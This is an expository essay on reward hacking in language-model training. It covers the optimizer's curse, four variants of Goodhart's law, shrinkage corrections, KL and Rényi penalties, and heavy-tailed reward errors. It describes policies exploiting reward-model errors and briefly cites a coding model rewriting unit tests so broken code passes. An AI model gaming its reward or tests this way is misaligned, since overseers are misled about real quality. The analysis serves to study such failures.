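# Reward hacking and the limits of statistical corrections for selection noise

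## Selecting on a noisy score, and the claim that statistics had already solved it

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting errors in the score instead of doing better at what its designers wanted. It is a practical concern for large language models because developers routinely train them to produce outputs that another program scores highly. Statisticians and decision analysts have long worked on a problem that looks much the same. Someone who estimates the value of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, and standard corrections exist for this. People disagree about how much of reward hacking those corrections can deal with, and most of the disagreement is about what kind of error the score contains.

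### Scores that stand in for what people want

The true reward is the quantity that the designers want to be high. For a chatbot, it might be how useful and honest an answer really is. Nobody can observe that for every answer, so developers optimize a substitute, the proxy reward. The proxy often comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human judgments of which of two answers is better, until it predicts such judgments reasonably well. Unit tests for code and grades from a second language model can also serve as proxies. The model that writes the answers is called the policy.

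There are two common ways to optimize against a proxy. Best-of-N leaves the policy as it is: the policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far, so that the training maximizes

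average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an output under the new policy and its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to outputs that were very unlikely under the starting policy. The coefficient β sets how heavily the training objective penalises this divergence.

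*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking as a central concern of this kind of training, along with the shift in what the policy writes during training. It cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which further optimization against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a stronger, "gold-standard" reward model, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Overoptimization is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) instead measures overoptimization by the gap between the optimized score and the score from a held-out reference model. The difference matters here because selection noise alone can produce such a gap.

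### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a policy generates ten answers, each with a true reward of 5, and the proxy reward adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, meaning that it averages 5 over many repetitions. But the highest of the ten scores averages about 6.54, because the top-scoring answer nearly always has a positive error. The highest score exceeds the true reward by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two answers, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. This excess keeps growing as answers are added, but more and more slowly.

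Smith and Winkler (2006) worked out these figures in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts that seems to have given the effect its name. They credited Brown (1974) and Harrison and March (1984) with earlier accounts. Harrison and March called the difference between the value a decision maker gets and the estimated value "postdecision surprise". A closely related effect in economics is the winner's curse, in which the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

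The general result needs very little. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Write μ(i) for the true value of option i and V(i) for its estimate. Let i\* be the option with the highest estimate, and i′ the option that is truly best. Then

V(i\*) − μ(i\*) ≥ V(i\*) − μ(i′) ≥ V(i′) − μ(i′).

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than i′, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than i\*. The errors do not affect which option is truly best, so its estimate is unbiased and the last term averages zero. The expected disappointment is therefore at least zero, and in practice nearly always positive.

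The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, since a clearly superior option tends to win with or without luck. The paper's original figures for unequal options were wrong, but the correction Smith and Winkler issued in 2007 did not change the qualitative pattern. Errors that all the options share also do less damage than independent ones. If a grader raises the scores of all ten answers by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

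In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad, but a naive estimate of their results is too optimistic. In the example above, picking the top answer does no harm, since every answer is worth 5. If the answers do differ, and the errors all follow the same normal distribution, the top-scoring answer is still the best choice. So in its simplest form the optimizer's curse predicts a gap between proxy reward and true reward, but not that true reward will fall as optimization continues. Explaining overoptimization by selection noise therefore requires adding something to the model.

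### Four ways for a proxy to fail

AI safety researchers usually discuss such failures under the name Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separated four mechanisms that had shared that name.

Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If a reward model with slightly noisy scores rates sixteen equally good summaries, the top score will go to the summary with the most favorable error. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental form of Goodhart's law and think it is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

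In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the estimator was too simple. A straight line may fit well over the observed range but badly outside it, where terms that used to be negligible dominate. The relationship itself may also change at some boundary, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. With language models, a reward model might be trained only on short answers, among which the longer ones were usually better, and then keep rewarding extra length even when an answer runs to thirty pages.

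Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. If accurate answers in the training data tended to cite sources, a policy can raise its score by adding citations without becoming more accurate.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals changes its behaviour in response to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive itself creates the problem, as in the possibly apocryphal story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A coding model that rewrites the unit tests so that its broken program passes is a similar case.

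The boundaries between these forms are not sharp. The citation example becomes adversarial if we think of the policy as an agent responding to an incentive, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for noise may do nothing to fix a grader that can be fooled.

### The claim that statisticians had solved it

The strongest version of the claim that statistics had already solved this problem rests on a short argument in probability. A proxy reward is an estimate of the true reward. Someone who has a prior, meaning a probability distribution over true rewards before any scoring, and a model of how scores arise from true rewards can compute each option's expected true reward given all the scores, then choose the option with the highest. With normal errors, this computation amounts to shrinkage, which pulls each estimate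 towards the prior mean and pulls noisier estimates harder.

The chosen option no longer falls short of its corrected estimate on average, because the choice depends only on the scores, and the expectation already takes them into account. Learning that an option was chosen therefore adds no further information about its error, however many options there are. Smith and Winkler proposed adjustments of this kind and called them "disciplined skepticism".

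The argument also doesn't require the errors to be independent or normal. A sufficiently rich statistical model could include the possibility that the reward model scores thirty-page answers too highly, and could lower those scores accordingly. A defender of the statistical view can therefore describe extremal failures as another kind of uncertainty to include in the statistical model.

People accept different parts of this claim. Some commenters in online discussions of AI alignment say only that regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart are close to identical. That seems right. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on choosing decision rules from data, likewise treats the winner's curse, postdecision surprise and the optimizer's curse as the same issue and as an instance of regression to the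 mean. But this equivalence covers only the regressional form of Goodhart's law, not the other three forms.

Gelman's version is about the remedy. In 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler, he published a paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu showing that the most natural estimate of a decision tree's value is biased. The paper offered two corrections. The parametric bootstrap simulates new data from a fitted model to estimate the bias. Hierarchical Bayesian inference uses the options themselves to estimate how much true values vary, and so how far to shrink the estimates. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. His post is about decision trees, and he makes no claim about AI in it.

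Writers on AI alignment have adopted the remedy. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, presented Bayesian modelling of the uncertainty as a fairly straightforward solution. Roger Dearnaley (2024), in *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*, compares regressional Goodhart to the look-elsewhere effect in particle physics, where searching many places for a signal will turn up some impressive fluctuations by chance. Physicists routinely correct for the number of places searched, and Dearnaley sees no need for new experiments to show that such a correction works. Some commenters go further and say that professional statisticians solved the relevant version of Goodhart's law decades ago. Beyond shrinkage, they recommend pessimism, which ranks options by a lower bound on their value so that uncertain options score lower.

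Demski and Garrabrant (2019), who take Goodhart's law very seriously, conceded part of this. In *Embedded Agency*, they called the regressional form the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). But they noted that the Bayesian calculation is very often intractable in the cases of interest, and that it can be trusted only if the truth is among the hypotheses the model can represent, an assumption they call realizability. (Statisticians call its failure misspecification.) They also expected the four forms to appear roughly in this order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They warned against concluding from success with some forms that Goodhart's law had been solved.

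Demski has since withdrawn even the limited concession. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he argues that the proof of zero disappointment assumes the prior is correct. A Bayesian with a wrong prior can keep seeing evidence that the estimates are too high, and updating on that evidence is not generally guaranteed to correct them. His revised view is that regressional Goodhart is defeated by calibration, which Bayesian methods do not always achieve. Estimates are calibrated in this sense when nobody could improve them by moving them systematically up or down.

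### Three conditions

The argument from probability is valid. Whether it applies to a language model in training depends on three conditions.

One condition is that the candidates are fixed before scoring. Best-of-N meets it fairly well, since the policy writes its N answers before any of them are scored. Reinforcement learning does not, because each round of scores changes what the policy writes next, and the changes favour whatever the reward model overrates. It is formally correct to treat all possible texts as the fixed set of candidates and training as a search through them, but the error model then has to cover every possible text, including kinds that nobody has ever scored. The condition also matters for sample splitting, which means choosing with one part of the data and evaluating with another. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, the evaluation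 avoids the winner's curse because the optimizer never uses the test outcomes. A developer who also trains against the held-out grader loses that protection.

Another condition is that the errors average to zero. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors do not vary randomly between gradings. If it overrates a confident tone by half a point, it does so for every confident answer, which is a systematic error. Averaging a hundred independent gradings would cut a random error with a standard deviation of 1 down to 0.1, but would not reduce the half-point error.

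Finally, the correction requires knowing the distribution of the errors. Demski and Garrabrant give an example that shows how much this knowledge helps. Let the true value be normally distributed with a variance of 1 (and, say, a mean of zero), and let the score be the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. Choosing the highest of many scores effectively ignores every option whose error was −10. A Bayesian who knows the error distribution can infer a true value of 1.3 from a score of either 11.3 or −8.7, and recovers nearly everything. But if the errors are really plus or minus 12 and the Bayesian still believes they are plus or minus 10, two options that are both worth 1.3 will appear to be worth 3.3 and −0.7. Dearnaley introduces his correction by assuming that the errors are normal and that their size can be estimated. Ben-Haim, after reporting that Smith and Winkler's method removes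 the curse, asks of its probability distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?" For a reward model, the natural answer would be to compare its scores with careful human judgments on outputs like the ones that optimization will select, but there may be few such outputs to judge before the optimization has run.

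## What shrinkage corrects and what it leaves unchanged

When these three conditions hold, shrinkage correctly predicts, on average, how good the chosen answer is. But if all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change which answer is chosen.

### The correction under normal noise

Let X be an answer's true reward, which is normally distributed across answers with mean m. The proxy reward is S = X + Z, where Z is normal noise with mean zero, independent of X. A designer sees only S and wants the best estimate of X.

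A natural estimate starts at m and moves some fraction b of the way towards the score, which gives m + b(S − m). If the error of this estimate were still correlated with the score, the designer could use the score to improve the estimate further. So the best b is the one that makes the correlation zero. The covariance between the error and the score is

Var(X) − b × [Var(X) + Var(Z)],

because S consists of X plus independent noise. This is zero when b = Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]. Since X and S are jointly normal, zero correlation also means independence, so the error averages zero at every possible score. The estimate is therefore the posterior mean, the average true reward of all answers with this score:

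E[X | S] = m + [Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))] × (S − m).

The fraction b is close to 1 when true rewards vary much more than the noise, and close to 0 when the scores are mostly noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this identity and shows that it holds approximately for noise of any shape if the true reward is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range.

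Suppose there are sixteen answers, with m = 0 and both variances equal to 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the top score averages about 2.50. Since b is one half, the winner's true reward averages about 1.25. A designer who takes the top score at face value expects twice the reward that the answer provides on average, while the shrunk estimate is right on average. Noise also leads the grader to choose worse answers, and shrinkage does not reduce that loss. An error-free grader would choose an answer worth 1.77 on average, so using the noisy grader loses about 0.52 of true reward.

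With a thousand answers, the top score averages about 4.58 and the winner's true reward about 2.29. The overestimate is larger, but the answer is also much better. Gao and colleagues point out that if this overestimate were the only problem, true reward would always rise with proxy reward. In their experiments it eventually fell, so either the noise had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law applied.

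### The same winner with a lower forecast

When every answer has the same prior mean m and the same noise variance, the posterior mean for an answer with score S is (1 − b)m + bS. Since b is positive, a higher score means a higher posterior mean. Best-of-N therefore returns the same answer with or without shrinkage, regardless of N or how noisy the scores are.

Shrinkage can still affect decisions that depend on something outside the ranking. Suppose a company already has a human-written reply known to be worth 1.5. The best of sixteen generated answers scores 2.50, which looks better, but its posterior mean is only 1.25, so the company should keep the old reply. Or suppose the company is considering generating a thousand answers instead of sixteen. The top score would rise by about 2.08, but the true reward would rise by only half as much, which may not justify the computing cost.

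### Rescaling the reward in KL-regularized training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty involves a trade-off between reward and divergence, so rescaling the reward does have an effect there. Replacing the proxy reward r with a + br turns the training objective into

average of (a + br) − β × KL = a + b × [average of r − (β/b) × KL].

Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not change which policy maximizes an expression. Shrinkage therefore yields the same best policy as the original reward with a KL coefficient of β/b. If b is one half, shrinkage is equivalent to doubling β. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, developers usually add the reward model's score at the end of an answer and spread the KL penalty over its tokens. Shrinkage and a larger β both make the final reward smaller relative to those penalties.

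The formula for the optimal policy gives the same result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the optimal probability of an output as proportional to its probability under the starting policy times exp(r/β). If a + br replaces r, the constant a multiplies every output's weight by the same factor and cancels. This leaves exp(br/β), which is the original factor with β replaced by β/b.

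That paper uses the same algebra to study reference resets, in which the developer repeatedly makes the current policy the new starting policy. In theory, k resets should give the same policy as a single run with a coefficient of β/k. In the experiments, the two procedures behaved alike on proxy reward, but resets led to significantly higher true reward. So the algebra describes the policy that perfect optimization would reach, and real training runs may differ from it in ways that affect true reward.

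A designer could also estimate a different b for each prompt, for instance because scores for poems are noisier than scores for arithmetic. In the ideal case, this is equivalent to using a separate KL coefficient for each prompt, and it doesn't change the ranking of answers to any one prompt.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about heavy-tailed reward errors, notes that developers often adjust β, the weight on the KL penalty, during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If they do, shrinking the reward by a constant factor should make no difference to the final policy, because the change in β will compensate for it.

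A larger β is also not clearly an improvement when the errors are normal. Suppose true reward X and noise Z are independent and normal across the starting policy's outputs. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(r/β) then raises the average true reward by Var(X)/β and the average noise by Var(Z)/β. If both variances are 1 and β is one half, the proxy reward rises by 4, of which 2 is real. If shrinkage doubles β, the proxy reward rises by 2, of which 1 is real, so the overestimate is smaller but the policy earns less true reward. A designer who also wants to stay close to the starting policy might accept that trade, but one who cares only about true reward has no reason to unless the errors are of some other kind. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though they caution that this could depend heavily on training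 settings.

### Scores that are not equally noisy

Shrinkage can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others, since each answer then has its own shrinkage factor b. Suppose true rewards have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Answer A has a score of 3 with a noise variance of 3, so its posterior mean is 0.75. Answer B has a score of 2 with a noise variance of one third, so its posterior mean is 1.5. B therefore has the higher expected true reward, even though A has the higher raw score.

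Differences in reliability between scores are easy to estimate when each score is an average. A score averaged over twenty raters, for example, is more reliable than one averaged over two. These differences are harder to estimate for an ordinary reward model, which produces a single number for each answer and no standard error.

Companies that run many online experiments do have standard errors. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for A/B tests at Meta, in which the company tries a product change on randomly chosen users. The method's posterior mean uses a separate noise variance and a separate prior variance for each experiment. The prior variance grows with the size of the measured effect, so the method barely shrinks very large effects. If the basic prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, ordinary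 shrinkage reduces a measured effect of 10 to 5, while this method reduces it to about 9.6. A measured effect of 2 becomes 1 under ordinary shrinkage and about 1.1 under this method.

This is reasonable if a few product changes have very large effects and the noise is well-behaved. It would work poorly for a reward model with heavy-tailed noise, where the highest scores would often contain the largest errors.

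Mudd and colleagues also explain when a Bayesian estimate needs further correction for selection. If a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that look best, the posterior mean already accounts for that selection. The company does need a further correction if it tests one change several times and analyses only the tests that succeeded. A developer who regrades the same answer until it gets a high score, and reports only that score, would need one too.

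### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a case that the noise model fits fairly well. A language model answers questions by following a short written instruction. It then sees four of its mistakes and proposes four new versions of the instruction. A program tests each version on a small set of selection questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule that Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. The main runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify questions by the type of answer they ask for (TREC), classify messages from bank customers (Banking77), and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 questions that they never used for selection.

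The same fixed rule marks answers right or wrong on both the selection questions and the held-out ones, so the error in an instruction's score comes almost entirely from testing it on few questions. With 16 questions, one lucky answer adds 6.25 percentage points to the score.

In a study whose hypotheses Hu and Tang wrote down in advance, the final instruction's score on 16 selection questions exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. For loops with 16 questions on Banking77, the reported improvement was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell slightly.

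Their model resembles the one above, except that the four candidates share part of the error, because they are tested on the same questions and compared with the same current instruction. This shared part cancels when the program compares the candidates with each other. The program can estimate the fraction b for the remaining part from its own records. It uses the results on individual questions to estimate the noise in the differences between candidates, and any spread in the measured gains beyond that noise is presumably real.

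Hu and Tang checked this by running loops in which they also scored every candidate on the held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The measured advantages differed from the held-out ones by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage brought them within 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the correction works on average over many choices. An estimate of b from a single run was much less precise.

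As in best-of-N, shrinkage does not change which of the four candidates ranks first. Hu and Tang prove this for their model. Shrinkage can only affect whether the program adopts the top candidate or keeps the current instruction.

That decision matters because most rewrites do harm. After the first generation, only 4 to 39 percent of them improved on the current instruction. If the average rewrite changes accuracy by μ, the true effects have variance s², and independent noise has variance e², the program should accept a rewrite only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². For example, if rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the threshold is 20 points. A rewrite with a measured gain of 15 points would, on average, lower accuracy by 1 point.

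In these loops, even well-behaved noise can make true performance fall, because a winning rewrite replaces an instruction that is already better than most of the candidates. In ordinary best-of-N, the alternative to the winner is just another answer from the same policy. Hu and Tang work out an extreme case in which every rewrite does equal harm and the program draws new selection questions each time. Greedy acceptance still adopts a rewrite occasionally, and each adoption looks like a gain while true accuracy gradually falls.

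Shrinkage would raise the threshold for adopting a rewrite in such cases, which could improve the loops, and it did improve isolated decisions. With 16 fresh questions per decision, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average. A Bayesian rule that took its prior from earlier runs did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted rewrites in only 8 percent of decisions instead of 44 percent. More than half of the rewrites it adopted were still harmful.

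Over whole runs with 16 questions, the advantage disappeared. Loops with the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy ones, with a standard error of 1.1. Hu and Tang also tried a form of sample splitting, in which the program chose a candidate using half of the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Those loops ended 1.6 points below greedy ones, with a standard error of 1.2. Splitting the questions would not reveal a bias that affects both halves. Neither rule showed a benefit, though the study could have missed a small one, since it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points from the Bayesian rule.

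A likely reason is that the loops reuse their selection questions. An instruction that wins partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and later candidates have to beat that score on the same questions. Greedy acceptance may already be more cautious than it appears. With 16 questions, adoptions that replaced an earlier winner overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the model for fresh questions. Hu and Tang say this pattern fits their explanation, but they did not test the cause directly.

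Reuse also limits how well shrinkage can correct the total gain that a loop reports. Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average. Shrinkage reduced this bias to 0.7 points, but it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks. The root-mean-square error therefore fell only from 15.5 to 10.7 points. Testing the original and current instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias and reduced the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra evaluations, about a tenth as many as the loop had already used to score candidates.

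The same overstatement appeared in GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. With 16 validation questions, its scores implied gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the noise model predicted, and Hu and Tang note that GEPA had already used the validation questions to select its pool of candidates. They did not study coding or agentic tasks. Their experiments changed only the instructions, so the results do not show what happens when training changes the policy in response to a flawed reward model.

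### A guarantee that assumes normal errors

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee against reward hacking for a modified form of best-of-N. The method was originally meant to protect privacy by adding random noise to the scores before choosing the highest-scoring answer. People's preference judgments can be sensitive, and without the noise, someone who sees enough selected answers may be able to work out whether a particular judgment was in the reward model's training data.

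The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, so choosing the answer with the highest noisy score is the same as drawing a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(score/σ), where σ is the scale of the noise. As the number of candidates grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches the policy that KL-regularized training would ideally produce with β = σ.

The guarantee bounds regret, the amount of true reward that the method loses compared with some better policy. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on the starting policy's answers. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the answers that the better policy would give, with higher values for worse coverage. With many candidates, and up to a constant factor, the bound is

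σC + ε²/σ + √C × ε.

The first term grows with σ because noisier selection relies less on the scores. The second grows as σ shrinks because sharper selection exploits more of the errors in the scores. The two balance at σ = ε/√C, where the total is 3√C × ε. Jain and colleagues take a lower bound from earlier work, which shows that no method that uses only sampled answers, their probabilities and their scores can guarantee less than a quarter of √C × ε.

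In ordinary best-of-N, the error in the selected answer's score grows without limit as candidates are added, while in their method it levels off at ε²/σ. This limit is the same quantity as Var(Z)/β in the calculation for KL-regularized training.

Both results assume that the reward model's errors on the starting policy's answers are normally distributed with mean zero. This excludes rare but very large errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and one answer in a million contains a phrase that adds another 10 to its score without improving the answer. A normal distribution would produce an error of that size less than once in 10²² answers. Yet the phrase raises the average squared error only from 1 to about 1.0001, so a designer who tested the reward model on ordinary answers would almost certainly miss it.

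With σ equal to one half, the formula for normal errors predicts an average error of 2 in the selected answer's score. But the phrase's extra 10 points multiply an answer's weight by exp(20), or about 485 million. With enough candidates, more than 99 percent of the selected answers would contain the phrase, and the average error would be about 12.

Jain and colleagues say that their qualitative conclusions still hold if one assumes only a given average squared error, but some formulas do not. They also propose a second method with a different penalty, whose regret bound requires bounded rewards but not normal errors. In both cases, a small average error on the starting policy's answers does not ensure a small error on the answers that selection favours.

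In experiments, the first method, a noisy version of best-of-N, helped most when the reward model was poor. With 4,096 candidates from a small language model on school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N with the weakest reward model was about 5 percent less accurate than the starting policy, while the noisy version roughly matched it. With the largest reward model, ordinary best-of-N improved accuracy by 6.5 percent and the noisy version by 5.8 percent.

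With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest score did worse than choosing at random. If the model's errors had been normal, equally large for every answer and independent of whether the answer was correct, choosing the highest score could not have been worse on average. So the noisy version helped with errors of some other kind, probably because it relied less on the highest scores, which can help regardless of why those scores are too high.

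## When independent noise has heavy tails

The shrinkage formula and the guarantee for noisy best-of-N both assume normal noise, which makes very large errors almost impossible. If such errors are more common, selection noise can lower true reward by itself, even when it averages zero and is independent of answer quality.

The upper tail of a distribution describes the chance of a value above t when t is large. For a standard normal distribution, this chance is about 1 in 44 for t = 2, 1 in 32,000 for t = 4 and less than 1 in a million billion for t = 8. If the chance is instead 1/t², it falls only from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16 to 1 in 64 for the same values of t. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the ratio of the chance of exceeding t to e^(−at) grows without limit as t increases. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed, though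 exponential ones lie on the boundary.

### What a very high score reveals

As before, the score is S = X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is independent noise. Suppose a designer keeps only answers that score at least t, and repeatedly raises t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves two results about the average true reward of the remaining answers.

If the tail of the noise shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and true reward has no upper limit, that average rises without limit. But if the noise is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, the average returns to what it was before selection. "Sufficiently heavier" means that the chance of true reward above t, divided by the chance of noise above t, shrinks faster than 1/t^p for some p greater than 1. The proof also requires a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailedness, called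 subexponentiality, which common heavy-tailed distributions satisfy.

The paper's title refers to this kind of failure, in which proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high and true reward is no better than at the start. When errors are independent, even this "catastrophic" failure doesn't push true reward below its starting average.

The tail of the noise affects how strongly a high score favors an answer worth 3 over an answer worth 0. With standard normal noise, the better answer is about 80,000 times as likely to score above 5, and about 170 billion times as likely to score above 10. With a 1/t² tail, it is about twice as likely to score above 10, but only 6 percent more likely to score above 100 and 0.6 percent more likely to score above 1,000. With this tail, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality. Some answers could still reach the threshold because they are extraordinarily good,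 but the condition on the tails makes them too rare to affect the average.

Exponential noise gives an intermediate result. If the noise has an exponential tail with a mean of 1, and true rewards are standard normal, the average true reward of the remaining answers levels off at 1.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also reports simulations of best-of-N with up to 65,536 candidates. The standard deviation of true reward was 2 and that of the error was usually 1, so most of the variation in scores came from true reward. With normal errors, the winner's true reward kept rising with N. With lognormal or Student t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it typically rose until N was somewhere between a hundred and a thousand, then declined. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, it never clearly improved.

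So the optimizer's curse can produce overoptimization without any systematic error in the scores.

### A large gain in proxy reward for almost no KL divergence

When proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can produce very high rewards more often than the starting policy does while incurring almost no KL penalty, even though such rewards are rare under the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows this by constructing such a policy.

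Let the proxy reward average zero under the starting policy, and let F be the chance that it exceeds t. Choose a constant c. The new policy raises the total probability of the answers above t from F to c/t, without changing their probabilities relative to each other. It scales down the probabilities of all other answers by a common factor. The KL divergence is then

(1 − c/t) × log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F)] + (c/t) × log[(c/t)/F].

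As t grows, 1 − c/t and 1 − F both approach 1, so the first term vanishes. The second term is less than (c/t) × log(1/F), because c/t is less than 1. If the tail is heavy, log(1/F) grows more slowly than t, so this term vanishes too. But answers above t have a proxy reward of more than t, so giving them a total probability of c/t raises the average by at least about c. For any c, however large, the policy's designer can make the KL divergence as small as they like by choosing a large enough t.

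For example, let F be 1/t², with c = 10 and t = 10,000. The starting policy produces an answer above t once in 100 million attempts, and the new policy does so once in 1,000. The first term is about −0.001 and the second is 0.001 × log(100,000), or about 0.0115, so the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). The proof guarantees that average proxy reward rises by about 10, but with this tail the answers above t average 2t, so the rise is about 20.

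With t = 1 million, the same rise requires a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. With c = 1,000 and t = 100 million, the average rises by about 2,000 with a divergence of about 0.00024 nats. If proxy rewards had a standard normal distribution instead, no policy with a divergence of 0.01 nats could raise the average by more than about 0.15. For a normal distribution, log(1/F) grows like t²/2, so the second term of the divergence increases with t.

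The result also applies to language models because they write by appending one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. For any distribution over texts, there is therefore a token-by-token policy that produces it.

The construction does not require errors to be independent of true reward. If true reward is light-tailed, a separate theorem shows that its average can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero. The policy then has a very high proxy reward but roughly the same true reward it started with.

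This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. With a 1/t² tail, the weights exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy have an infinite average for every β, so the formula does not define a policy. Training has no optimal policy to converge to, so the result depends on how training proceeds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that proxy reward and KL divergence would probably both keep growing, and that true reward might then grow too.

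The paper gives less reason for optimism when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its answers, how often it writes an answer with a huge error, and how large that error is. Larger errors increase the KL divergence, so to stay near the target the policy has to write them less often or give up some quality. Once errors account for most of the proxy reward, giving up quality sacrifices a smaller share of that reward. This argument makes the outcome plausible but does not prove it.

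The paper also reports a training run that ended this way. A Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters was trained on a proxy reward equal to an ordinary reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted β in the same way. The policy first wrote fairly normal text that used "the" slightly too often, and later text made up mostly of that word, with proxy rewards above a billion. The error was artificial, and the paper notes that capping the rewards would have prevented this result.

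### Penalizing large probability ratios

The construction works because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose using Rényi divergence instead. For an order α greater than 1, it is

1/(α − 1) × log(average of ratio^α),

where the ratio is how many times as likely an answer has become, and the average is over the starting policy's answers. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence.

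In the example with c = 10, the answers above t become 10t times as likely. With an order of 3, the average of the cubed ratio is about 1,000t. The divergence is about 8.1 nats for t = 10,000 and 10.4 for t = 1 million, so it now increases as the favored answers become more extreme.

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the rise in average proxy reward, provided the chance of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws such as 1/t². For a 1/t² tail, the rise is still limited if the order is above 2. The theorem concerns only proxy reward, so it does not guarantee that true reward improves.

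In their experiments, they made rewards heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking, so best-of-N would choose the same answers. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. All the runs used the same coefficient β, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the Rényi penalties were at least as strict as the KL penalty for any given policy. Some of the benefit may have come from the stricter penalty.

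### The posterior mean on a fixed set of answers

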